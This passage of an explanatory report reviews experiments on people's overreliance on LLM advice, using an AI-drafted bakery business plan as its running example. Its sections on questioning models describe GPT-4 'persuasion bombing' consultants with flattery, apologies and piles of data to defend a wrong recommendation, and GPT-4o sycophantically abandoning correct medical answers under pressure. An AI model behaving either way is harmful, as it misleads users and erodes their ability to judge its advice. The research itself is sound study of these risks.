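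| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance but hardly changed overall accuracy, because participants seem to have lost most of what they gained on bad advice by doing worse on good advice. If a quarter of the advice was wrong, participants who saw it immediately must have been right in roughly 72% of the cases where the AI was right, compared with about 67% for those with a forcing design. When the AI was wrong, participants with a forcing design still did much worse than people who had no AI.

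A pause can help users find only the errors they know enough to recognize. Waiting 30 seconds to see the rent estimate won't teach the bakery owner anything about rents. Asking her for her own answer first is more promising. If she writes down what she expects to pay, a draft that differs by $1,000 will stand out. If she lists the permits she needs before seeing the draft, she may remember the one for the ovens. Such a list is one of the few checks that can catch an omission, but it won't help a first-time founder who has never heard of the permit.

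Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants how much they enjoy demanding mental work, and forcing worked better for those who enjoy it more. In that group, forcing reduced acceptance of the wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only the first group made significantly more correct complete decisions, including the replacement, when the AI was wrong.

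### Warnings, highlights and missing answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three interventions using advice from GPT-4o. Their 400 online participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in photographs of two jars. They answered alone, saw the advice, and answered again. The researchers prepared good and bad advice for each question and randomly chose which one each participant saw.

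One group saw a warning under every piece of advice. The warning began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For a second group, the researchers highlighted words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability, in red if it was below about 37% and in pink if it was higher but still below about 61%. For a third group, they removed the final answer, so participants had to work it out from the model's reasoning.

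| LSAT questions | Followed wrong advice | Ignored right advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 56% | 34% | 1.17 |
| Warning | 44% | 29% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 38% | 48% | 1.35 |
| No final answer | 37% | 42% | 1.54 |

The ratio is the share of right advice that people followed divided by the share of wrong advice they followed. A person who can't tell right advice from wrong would score 1. Bo and colleagues count switching from one wrong answer to another as overreliance, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of Schemmer and colleagues.

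All three interventions appear to have reduced overreliance, with the clearest evidence for the highlights and the missing answer. But people in those two groups also seem to have ignored more correct advice, so they may have become generally more reluctant to follow the model. Only the warning significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04), and none of the three did on the jar task. The researchers tested this ratio 12 times across both tasks, so one result at that level could easily be due to chance.

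There are other reasons to doubt that a standing warning would protect the bakery owner. Participants saw the warning only four times, and Bo and colleagues point out that people learn to ignore a warning that never changes. Blanchard and colleagues review an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to whether medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Lawyers have had plenty of warnings, yet by May 2026 a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations.

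The highlights can also mislead, because they show uncertainty about words rather than claims. A model might give "shop" and "bakery" similar probabilities, which doesn't matter, but assign a high probability to a wrong rent figure. An owner who used the colours as a guide would then check the wrong part of the sentence.

Every participant in this experiment, including those who saw only the advice, had to answer alone first, which is already a form of cognitive forcing. The results therefore show what the interventions add after people have thought about the question, which owners usually haven't done when they ask an LLM for a complete draft.

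### The cost in time and satisfaction

The more work an intervention required, the longer people took. In the jar task, participants who had to calculate the answer themselves spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their time on the original question, as those who saw the advice in full. Highlights also added time, but the warning added little. Some people seem to have decided that the advice was not worth the effort. When it left out the final answer, the share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%.

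Users rated the advice as less helpful with any of the three interventions, and those who saw highlights also found it less accurate and said it gave them less confidence. In the meal experiment, people found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Buçinca and colleagues found that when the advice was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

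This makes forced pauses difficult to sell. A founder who has to answer six questions before seeing her draft can switch to a chatbot without them. A bank or consulting firm can require its staff to use a tool with these questions, but staff who resent it may click through without reading them.

User satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a check works. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. A survey of users' confidence would not show a company how many errors they had missed.

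### Questions about the model's approach

The question asked may matter as much as the pause itself. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied how 214 people reviewed an AI's plan, meaning the list of steps it will follow to complete a writing task. The five tasks included analysing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes. GPT-4o had written the steps and the resulting drafts in advance. The researchers planted one fault in each of three tasks: an incorrect step, a missing step, or a set of irrelevant steps.

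Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to pick a step and identify the assumption behind it. Others chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest faults, and those who considered what might go wrong missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the evidence does not establish that asking either question is better than asking neither.

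A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. People who looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback in the main results but the least accurate in the adjusted analysis, where they did significantly worse than the control group. The tasks with planted faults were also harder in the main results but easier in the adjusted analysis. The researchers may have counted errors as successes in one of the analyses. If they did so in the adjusted one, people who looked for assumptions were significantly more accurate than the control group, which was asked no question.

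Looking for assumptions did not noticeably increase the overall effort people reported. Participants found the combination of both questions the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, half preferred the question about assumptions. One of them had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start, and the question led them to a step that relied on information the AI did not have. Another participant said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

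The same question would suit a business plan. An owner who asks what the sales forecast assumes may learn that it depends on 300 customers a day, which she can compare with the number at her first shop. Asking what would happen if sales fell short helps her decide how much to borrow, but it doesn't help her find the number that might be wrong. She still can't tell from these answers whether the assumption will hold in three years.

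### Pausing only where it matters

Requiring a pause for every claim would become tedious in a plan with 50 of them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest interventions for the few decisions they are likely to improve. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and others in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people find its mistakes in three kinds of task.

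The most recent test, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), comes from medicine. The researchers randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases with or without a nudge, a prompt that steers people without forcing them. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in three of them. The nudge group also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard test. Each recommendation they saw came with an accuracy score and a traffic light, both based on the average rating from three other LLMs.

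Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the nudge group's diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the plausible range runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. The score measures reasoning quality across all six cases, not the rate of overreliance. The physicians saw the general accuracy figure and the traffic lights together, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

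A similar traffic light in a business plan could prompt the bakery owner to check the rent before she signs a lease. It would be less useful beside the third-year sales forecast, since the models rating the forecast would have no more information about the bakery's future than the model that wrote it.

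## Checking a proposal by questioning the model or asking a second one

When the bakery owner doubts the rent in her draft, she can type "Are you sure?" into the same chat. This takes seconds and can be done in any chatbot, but it helps only if the model is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Researchers have recorded GPT-4 arguing for wrong business advice when questioned, and a later model, GPT-4o, changing correct medical decisions.

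### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Steven Randazzo and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and Warwick examined what GPT-4 wrote when Boston Consulting Group consultants questioned its advice. The consultants were apparently working on the Kleding case, in which GPT-4 recommended the wrong clothing brand. Ferrazzi and Smith write in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them* that the consultants challenged the model by checking its facts, exposing flaws in its answer or pushing back against it.

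Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes how the replies escalated. At first, GPT-4 repeated its recommendation more forcefully and added supporting statistics. If a consultant pressed further, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and openness, but the conclusion stayed the same. If the consultant still objected, GPT-4 used a wider range of arguments, combining claims of credibility, further reasoning and appeals to its partnership with the consultant. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

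Suppose the bakery owner questions the $2,000 rent. The first reply adds a table of average rents in three nearby districts. She objects that her street is more expensive, and the second reply praises her attention to detail, promises a careful review, and gives the same figure. After her third objection, the model explains how a rent of $2,000 fits "our" growth strategy. The three replies add a page of text but don't include a listing for a shop on her street.

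Such replies are hard to dismiss because they look like a proper review. GPT-4 apologised for errors but presented them as minor, and it laid out its calculations. In one reply, it blamed the consultant for not providing any financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model gave consultants so much unrequested data and analysis that it could overwhelm them and lead them to override their own judgement. Each new table also takes time to check, which gives people a reason to stop checking if they weigh the effort against the benefit.

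### The size of the study and what it measured

Published accounts disagree about how many consultants took part. Walsh gives 72, while Stackpole (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, gives 244. Both numbers probably come from the same experiment. In the original BCG experiment, 119 consultants worked on the Kleding case with GPT-4 alone and 125 with GPT-4 and an overview, for a total of 244. The 72 would then be those who tried to check GPT-4's output.

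Walsh also reports 4,339 prompts, which fits a group of 244 better than one of 72. Consultants with GPT-4 spent about half an hour on the Kleding case, so 72 people would have had to write 60 prompts each, or one every 30 seconds. For 244 people, the average would be a more believable 18. In a Fortune article (2026) about a companion study, the researchers reported nearly 5,000 interactions among 244 consultants.

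The figure of 132 validation attempts, the least certain of these numbers, comes from a newsletter by Skills4Good AI, which sells courses in auditing AI. If it is right and each of the 72 consultants made at least one attempt, at most 30 of them made three or more. If each stage also followed a separate attempt, fewer than half of the consultants saw all three stages.

Randazzo and colleagues categorised GPT-4's replies. Walsh reports no figure for how many consultants changed their recommendation after reading them, so the study is not evidence of how often persuasion bombing works. Randazzo told Walsh that users may be persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. That may well happen, but to count such cases the researchers would need to know which brand each consultant favoured before arguing with GPT-4.

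The companion study offers indirect evidence. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* explains that the researchers sorted the 244 consultants by how they worked with GPT-4. "Cyborgs" (60%) worked with it throughout the task, sometimes taking its advice and sometimes pushing back. "Centaurs" (14%) kept control of the analysis and asked narrow questions, such as how to calculate a growth rate. "Self-automators" (27%) handed over nearly the whole task. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44% of the self-automators, or about 12% of all the consultants, submitted GPT-4's output unchanged.

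The centaurs recommended the right brand most often. The cyborgs did worse, even though questioning the model's output was part of how they worked. This fits the idea that arguing with GPT-4 gave little protection against its errors. But the consultants chose their own way of working, so the centaurs may have done better because some of them already understood the case and needed only a formula from GPT-4.

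The persuasion study also does not compare these replies with those GPT-4 gave when it was right. A model should defend a correct answer, and might do so with the same tables and apologies. The replies would be a sign of error only if they differed from those the model gives when it is right.

### A 2023 model and a disputed answer

Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, calls the study's view of AI dated because it used the GPT-4 of 2023. The objection is fair as it applies to how often chatbots defend errors today, because developers change how their models respond to criticism and a newer model might solve the Kleding case on its first attempt. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are built for "adoption and stickiness". If so, companies would have a lasting reason to make persuasive models, but this is the researchers' interpretation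 of one model's behavior.

Downes also doubts that the case has a correct answer, and writes that a business student might defend a different choice against a professor too. Strategy cases do often have several defensible answers, but 84.5% of the consultants who worked without AI chose the brand the researchers considered right, so the answer was not just one professor's opinion. If GPT-4's choice was defensible, it was reasonable for the model to keep recommending it, but its flattery and promises of more effort were not evidence for any brand.

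Downes adds that LLMs imitate how people respond when asked to validate an answer. People who have to justify their work often look for arguments in its favour, which is a reason not to rely on asking the model "Are you sure?" The bakery owner would do better to ask which listing the rent came from, because she can open the listing and check.

### Models that give way

A model can also agree too readily. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested this in medicine, where the researchers could compare answers with known correct ones. After GPT-4o made a correct decision, they repeated the same kind of pressure for ten turns without adding any information.

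GPT-4o changed its answer in 22.7% of cases when the user simply disagreed, more often than under any other kind of pressure, but it usually returned to the right answer after about one turn. When the user suggested a specific wrong answer, GPT-4o changed less often but tended to keep the new answer, and only 84.1% of its decisions were still right by the end, the lowest figure for any kind of pressure. Claiming to be a physician had less effect, changing the answer in under 10% of cases. The first change typically came between the fourth and sixth turns, so a user who stops after two objections would rarely see it.

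Suppose the bakery owner hoped for 300 customers a day and the model forecasts 200. If she keeps saying that 300 sounds more realistic, she may eventually get a forecast of 300 without any new information about the street. She could then mistake her own hope for independent support. Asking what the forecast assumes about passing trade would avoid suggesting the answer.

Ferrazzi and Smith cite Anthropic research that found leading assistants can favour answers that match a user's views over more truthful ones, and that people's ratings can reward this. They also cite a Stanford study in which 11 models affirmed users' actions in personal matters substantially more often than other people did. This tendency can coexist with persuasion bombing. GPT-4's replies flattered the consultants but kept the same conclusion, and GPT-4o kept its correct decisions in more than three-quarters of cases even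 under the pressure that changed its answer most often.

In an invented example, a plan contains 50 claims, five of them wrong, and the owner asks the model "Are you sure?" about each one. The model withdraws three of the wrong claims and nine of the right ones, so nine of the 12 claims it withdraws are right.

| Model's response | Right claims | Wrong claims | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the claim | 9 | 3 | 25% |
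| Keeps the claim | 36 | 2 | 5% |

Before she asked, each claim had a 10% chance of being wrong. The claims the model withdrew each have a 25% chance, so those are worth checking first. But if she accepts every withdrawal, she removes nine correct claims along with three errors, and two errors stay in the plan. If the model withdrew correct and incorrect claims at the same rate, its withdrawals would not help her find the errors.

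### A newer model and a flood-barrier budget

A newer study of conversation, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), measured decisions as well as attitudes. It asked 407 people in the United Kingdom about Harborview, a fictional city that wanted an automatic flood barrier. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and decided again.

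The researchers instructed the assistant to argue against the experts and gave it the same counterarguments for every participant. They told it not to recommend a decision or disagree with the experts openly, but it ended its answers by encouraging participants to reconsider the budget.

Of the participants who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the chat, depending on which version of the assistant they used. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it changed to approval. The researchers had written both the experts' assessment and the counterarguments as opinions, with no correct answer, so these percentages measure how often participants switched, not how often they relied on the assistant when it was wrong.

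The experiment by Yazan and colleagues does not establish their suggestion that users are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. The assistant's arguments always came last, and the experts could not reply. No group read the same counterarguments on paper, heard them from a person, or reconsidered without new arguments. Some participants may have changed their minds because the counterarguments were good, regardless of who made them. The decision also had no financial consequences for them, whereas an owner who signs a lease has to pay the rent.

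Evidence from politics suggests that conversation can make a model's arguments more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found GPT-4o substantially more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Participants had to complete only two turns to be paid, but the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Business decisions may differ, because an owner can check some claims against her own accounts.

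The flood-barrier experiment also varied the assistant's style. Some versions praised participants' questions and used emojis, some explained points through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, some did both, and some did neither. The plain version lowered people's confidence in the experts most. Adding only warmth or only personal references weakened that effect by about seven points, but adding both left it about the same. None of these differences detectably changed people's decisions.

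Walsh reports that the persuasion study's researchers suggest asking for neutral, academic answers instead of confident, narrative ones. Neutral answers may be easier to read critically, but the case for this advice is weaker because people who argued with a plain GPT-5.4 assistant changed their decisions about as often as those who argued with a friendly one. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly followed the assistant more often, although they trusted its competence less.

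The experiment shows that people may reverse more than half of their initial approvals after a short conversation with a newer model, even when the model's arguments are no more correct than the experts'. GPT-5.4 opposed the experts because the researchers told it to, and participants chose from prepared questions or added their own, so the experiment does not show that a newer model defends its own mistakes when a user objects.

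### Asking a second model

Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat and advise companies to use a judge model, an LLM that assesses or criticises another LLM's output. The bakery owner can do this herself by pasting the plan into a different chatbot and asking it to find errors. A planning tool can do it automatically by sending the first model's plan to the judge with a list of criteria. The judge returns a score, a verdict or a list of objections, which the tool shows to the owner or sends back to the first model for revision. If the tool revises the plan without showing her the objections, she can't tell which parts were in doubt.

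The errors a model can find when judging a plan depend on the information it receives. With the plan alone, it can spot sections that contradict each other or monthly costs that don't add up. It also needs the owner's original answers to notice that the price of a loaf in the plan differs from the one the owner gave. It may need a property listing to correct the rent, or the city's rules to find the missing permit.

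Giving the whole chat to the model checking a proposal could be a mistake, because it would then read the first model's arguments for the proposal. Ferrazzi and Smith recommend validating important work in a separate session, with a second model, a structured test or another reviewer. If the same model checks the proposal in a fresh chat, it no longer sees the earlier arguments, but it still draws on the same training.

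Companies already sell products built on this idea. Ferrazzi and Smith describe Scout, a platform for AI agents in which several agents compete and the system records their votes, while a separate critic monitors for manipulation and unreliable output. They write that structured disagreement is one of the few reliable ways to reduce a model's persuasive influence on users. They base this partly on interviews with people who build such systems. They give no error rates for Scout, so readers can't tell how many mistakes its critic catches.

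LLMs can judge accurately when they have a correct answer to compare with. In the original BCG experiment, GPT-4 and BCG consultants both marked whether participants had solved the Kleding case, and they agreed more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 had recommended the wrong brand when it worked on the case itself. Marking was much easier because it presumably only required comparing each recommended brand with the right one. A judge could check the bakery's rent almost as easily if the tool gave it the landlord's listing. Without the listing, it would have to work out the rent itself, as the first model did.

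The results are less clear for whole proposals, which have no answer key. The studies of MIT Solve's screening tool and of LLM scores for startup competition entries measured agreement with people. Neither tested whether an LLM can find the errors in another LLM's draft.

This evidence applies best to a lender or competition organiser who needs to sort many plans. It is less useful to someone writing a plan. The bakery owner, for example, couldn't tell from a score of 7 out of 10 that she should call the letting agent. She needs the judge to identify the doubtful claim and give a sound reason for doubting it, but MIT Solve's staff often disputed the tool's reasons even when they agreed with its verdict.

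The trial in which physicians saw traffic lights based on other LLMs' ratings is better evidence that a second opinion can help the person making a decision, although it could not isolate the effect of the lights. A physician can compare a red light with the patient's symptoms, while a founder who sees one beside "compete on quality" has much less to compare it with.

A judge can also raise doubts about parts of a plan that are right. The assistant in the flood-barrier experiment acted much like a one-sided critic, and most people who had approved the budget changed their minds after hearing its objections. If the bakery owner asks a second model for everything wrong with her plan, it may argue persuasively against opening an hour earlier, even though that change would have increased her profit. She can limit this risk by asking it to support each objection with a source, a calculation or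 a contradiction in the plan, and to say so if it finds no error.

Arguing with the second model brings back the original problem, because the model may withdraw an objection the owner dislikes if she keeps repeating the answer she wants. GPT-4o withdrew some of its correct medical decisions in this way.

### When an automatic check leaves fewer errors

Even a judge that catches real errors can make the final plan worse if the owner checks less carefully because of it. Suppose a draft contains N errors and she catches a share h0 of them when she works without a judge. The number left in the plan is:

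N × (1 − h0)

An automatic check now catches a share v of the errors, and the tool corrects them. The owner reviews what remains but is less careful, so she catches only a share h1 of the errors that the check missed. The number left is:

N × (1 − v) × (1 − h1)

The check leaves fewer errors when the second number is smaller than the first:

(1 − v) × (1 − h1) < 1 − h0

Solving for v gives the break-even point:

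v > (h0 − h1) / (1 − h1)

With invented numbers, suppose the owner catches half of the errors on her own (h0 = 0.5) but only a tenth of the remaining ones when she knows about the check (h1 = 0.1):

(0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.44

The check must catch more than 44% of the errors to improve the plan. The table applies these rates to a draft with 20 errors.

| Share the check catches | Errors that reach the owner | Errors she catches | Errors left |
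|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 30% | 14 | 1.4 | 12.6 |
| 44% | 11.1 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 60% | 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |

A check that catches 30% of errors removes six of the draft's 20 errors before the owner sees it, yet the final plan contains more errors than it would have without the check, because she no longer catches nearly nine errors that she used to find herself.

The break-even point depends mainly on how much less careful she becomes. If her catch rate falls from 50% to 40%, the check needs to catch 17% of the errors to make up for it. If she stops reading altogether, it must catch more than half. If she stays as careful as before, any check that catches at least one error helps, provided it doesn't introduce new ones.

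None of the business experiments measured these rates, but Skitka's simulated flights give a rough idea of how much less people can notice when they have an aid. For the six events that the automated aid failed to announce, students without the aid noticed 97% and students with it noticed 59%. At those rates, an aid has to announce 93% of all events for students using it to miss no more than students without it. Skitka's aid announced 94%, so it would have left only slightly fewer events unnoticed, assuming that students never missed one it announced. Watching gauges differs from reading a plan, and few owners would find 97% of the errors in a draft. But the comparison shows that a check with a high catch rate may add little when people were already good at the task.

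A check is less likely to reach the break-even point when both models make the same errors. LLMs are trained on similar text, so two of them may both fail to flag an outdated rent or a fashionable strategy. Romasanta and colleagues found that various LLMs prefer current buzzwords, which suggests that even a second model from another company might approve the advice to stand out through quality and local partnerships.

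Suppose the judge cannot catch a share s of the errors because it would make them too, and catches a share c of the others. Its overall catch rate is then:

v = (1 − s) × c

With the invented break-even point of 44%, if the models share 30% of their errors, the judge has to catch more than 63% of the rest (0.44 / 0.70). If they share 60%, the judge can catch at most 40% of all errors, so the final plan will be worse than if the owner had checked it alone.

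Shared errors may also be harder for the owner to catch. A claim that two models accept is likely to sound plausible, and the judge's approval could make it more convincing. If she catches 5% of what the judge missed instead of 10%, the break-even point rises from 44% to 47%. A company that wants to know whether its judge helps has to count the errors left after people have reviewed the plan, with and without the judge, because testing the judge alone gives only v.

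The formula gives every error the same weight and leaves out correct claims that the judge removes. A judge that corrects ten small price errors but misses the permit error could exceed the break-even point and still leave the bakery unable to use its ovens. For the few claims where an error would cost the most, the owner can check a source that doesn't depend on either model's training, such as the letting agent for the rent or the city's permit office for the ovens.

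## Training people to judge AI proposals

A bakery owner can check the rent in an AI-drafted business plan by calling the letting agent, but first has to recognize that the figure is worth checking. Employers hope that training will teach people to recognize this. "Training" can mean three activities with different effects, although many courses mix them.

Lessons in prompting change the draft by teaching people how to ask an LLM for what they need. If a business owner learns to give the model her accounts and tell it to leave unknown figures blank, the draft may contain fewer errors, but she will be no better at spotting those that remain.

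Lessons about failure teach professionals how LLMs work and where they go wrong. They can change how much professionals doubt a plan and, if they are specific enough, which parts they doubt. A warning that LLMs sometimes invent facts applies to every line of the plan, but someone who has learned that LLMs often get local rents wrong knows to check the rents first.

People can practise by reviewing drafts that contain known errors, then seeing which errors they missed and which correct claims they rejected. This feedback could make them better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones, because they find out how good their judgement is.

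Training can make people reject more AI claims without making them better at telling which are wrong. Suppose a plan has 50 claims, five of them wrong, and the owner rejects 20% of them more or less at random. She removes one wrong claim and nine right ones. After a lecture on invented facts, she rejects 60%, still at random, and removes three wrong claims and 27 right ones. If she had instead practised recognising implausible rents and fees, she might have removed three wrong claims and only nine right ones. Her overreliance rate, the share of wrong claims she accepts, falls from 80% to 40% in both cases, but after the lecture she rejects 18 more right claims than she would after the practice.

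### Lessons in prompting

The BCG consultants who had an overview of prompting did no better on the Kleding case than those with GPT-4 alone, and probably did worse. A small later experiment gave more encouraging results on the advice people receive. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did this before and after a lesson on either prompting in general or sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user.

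People whose own rankings were poor also got poorer advice, because the assistant tended to build on what they told it. After the lessons, the assistant copied their mistakes less and gave better advice, but some errors still carried over. These results are preliminary, and because everyone had one of the two lessons, the experiment can't show how much people would have improved on a second attempt without one.

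The bakery owner could apply the same lesson by asking for a customer forecast before she mentions her own hopes, but she would still have to decide whether to believe the forecast.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

Physicians who had taken a much longer course could still be misled by wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a test of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, which Qazi and colleagues ran before their trial of traffic lights. All had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

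The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
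| Diagnostic accuracy | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The accuracy score covers the diagnoses the physicians considered, the evidence they gave for and against each, and the next steps they proposed. Since half of the cases contained errors, the drop in accuracy on those cases was probably about twice the average, or 28 points.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), required every physician to finish the course before taking part. The results suggest that training does not remove automation bias, but without an untrained group for comparison, they can't show whether training reduces it.

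The 14 points probably also reflect the loss of useful help, not just automation bias, because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none. In a companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians diagnosed cases with or without an LLM. Those who had the LLM averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who didn't. A physician in the first trial who spotted and ignored every planted error would therefore have missed out on useful help, and would probably have scored below a colleague with sound advice. A third group with no AI would have separated this lost help from the harm of following bad advice.

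In the companion trial, the LLM working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. Even after training, the physicians didn't use some of its good advice. A course that taught them only to be suspicious of the LLM might have widened that gap.

### Warnings about AI as a source

Two experiments with 1,223 people in total show that a lesson can lower trust in AI without protecting people from a particular false claim. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave participants a misleading ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some participants first read a short passage explaining that AI systems reflect biases in their training data and produce false claims. Everyone then rated their trust in AI-generated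 information and their agreement with statements about the economy.

Reading the warning lowered people's general trust in AI, but the article still influenced them about as much as it influenced people who had not seen the warning. The article was also about as persuasive under a human author's name as under ChatGPT's.

The second experiment used a longer warning, which said that AI tools can invent experts, statistics and research. The article that followed contained such fabrications, including a made-up professor's finding that tax incentives for technology startups had raised innovation by 30%. This claim resembles a market statistic in a business plan. Trust fell again, but the drop in the article's influence was not statistically significant (p = 0.071).

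A 77-word correction shown after the article did reduce the article's influence (p = 0.008). It stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. Only people who got both the warning and the correction ended up with views the researchers could not distinguish from those of people who had never read the article.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warned participants may have known too little about economics to find the flaws. The bakery owner would have the same problem judging a figure for the local cake market. However, the correction was not significantly more effective than the warning in a direct comparison, so the second experiment does not rule out a small benefit from warnings.

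*Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, a follow-up with 400 people, did find such a benefit. Participants read a misleading article about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A written warning reduced the article's influence on their beliefs, and a warning with an educational activity reduced it more, although neither removed it. This is a point in favour of including practice in training.

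Urging people to be suspicious can backfire. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with an AI whose advice got worse over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to lower it. The AI was not an LLM, but the invented lecture carries the same danger.

### Experiments with AI-literacy lessons

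Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether a lesson about ChatGPT makes students less likely to follow its wrong advice. They randomly assigned final-year high-school students to a control group or to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

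Students adopted 52.1% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. A short written lesson did not significantly reduce that rate, and it made students ignore more of the correct advice, according to the University of Warwick's summary of the study. The lesson taught them to doubt ChatGPT without teaching them to recognise its mistakes. Because the lesson was so short, this result is not evidence against longer courses.

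Many courses measure their success by asking participants what they have learned. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports an experiment with 313 American adults that tested a lesson in which people play the part of an LLM in training. Those who took the lesson rated their AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 in the control group. These ratings show that people felt better informed, but they don't measure whether people caught more errors.

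A workshop that included practice had more visible effects on behaviour. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop on how LLMs work and fail. In small groups, the workshop pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with an LLM. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

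| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils from the workshop also judged the LLM's answers more accurately and got modestly higher marks. Their self-rated knowledge of AI did not reliably predict their behavior, which is another reason to distrust questionnaires as a measure of whether training worked.

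The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's because the timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test. Clerc and colleagues did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources or test whether they could, and this is the skill a business plan needs most. Asking the model a follow-up question might improve a vague market description, but it won't reveal what landlords charge.

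### AI literacy and misjudging one's own work

Knowing more about AI may not help people judge how well they perform when using it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 LSAT problems with AI. People at every skill level overestimated their performance, and those with higher AI literacy overestimated it more, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*.

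The result is a correlation among people who already differed in AI literacy, so it doesn't show that a course makes anyone overconfident. Confident people may be more likely to take up AI early. But the correlation is a reason for a company to review plans even from its most experienced AI users.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, raise a similar concern based on a pilot course for 185 medical students. After a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the other students did.

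Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not seem to distinguish helpful from harmful influence. This slightly overstates what the ratings show, because students rated how much the AI had influenced them, not whether it had helped. They could recognise that they had changed their minds, but they needed the correct diagnosis to learn whether they had been right to do so. The researchers recommend a teacher-led discussion after the exercise. The pilot did not test whether such a discussion helps students do better on the next case.

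### Finding errors in one's own plan

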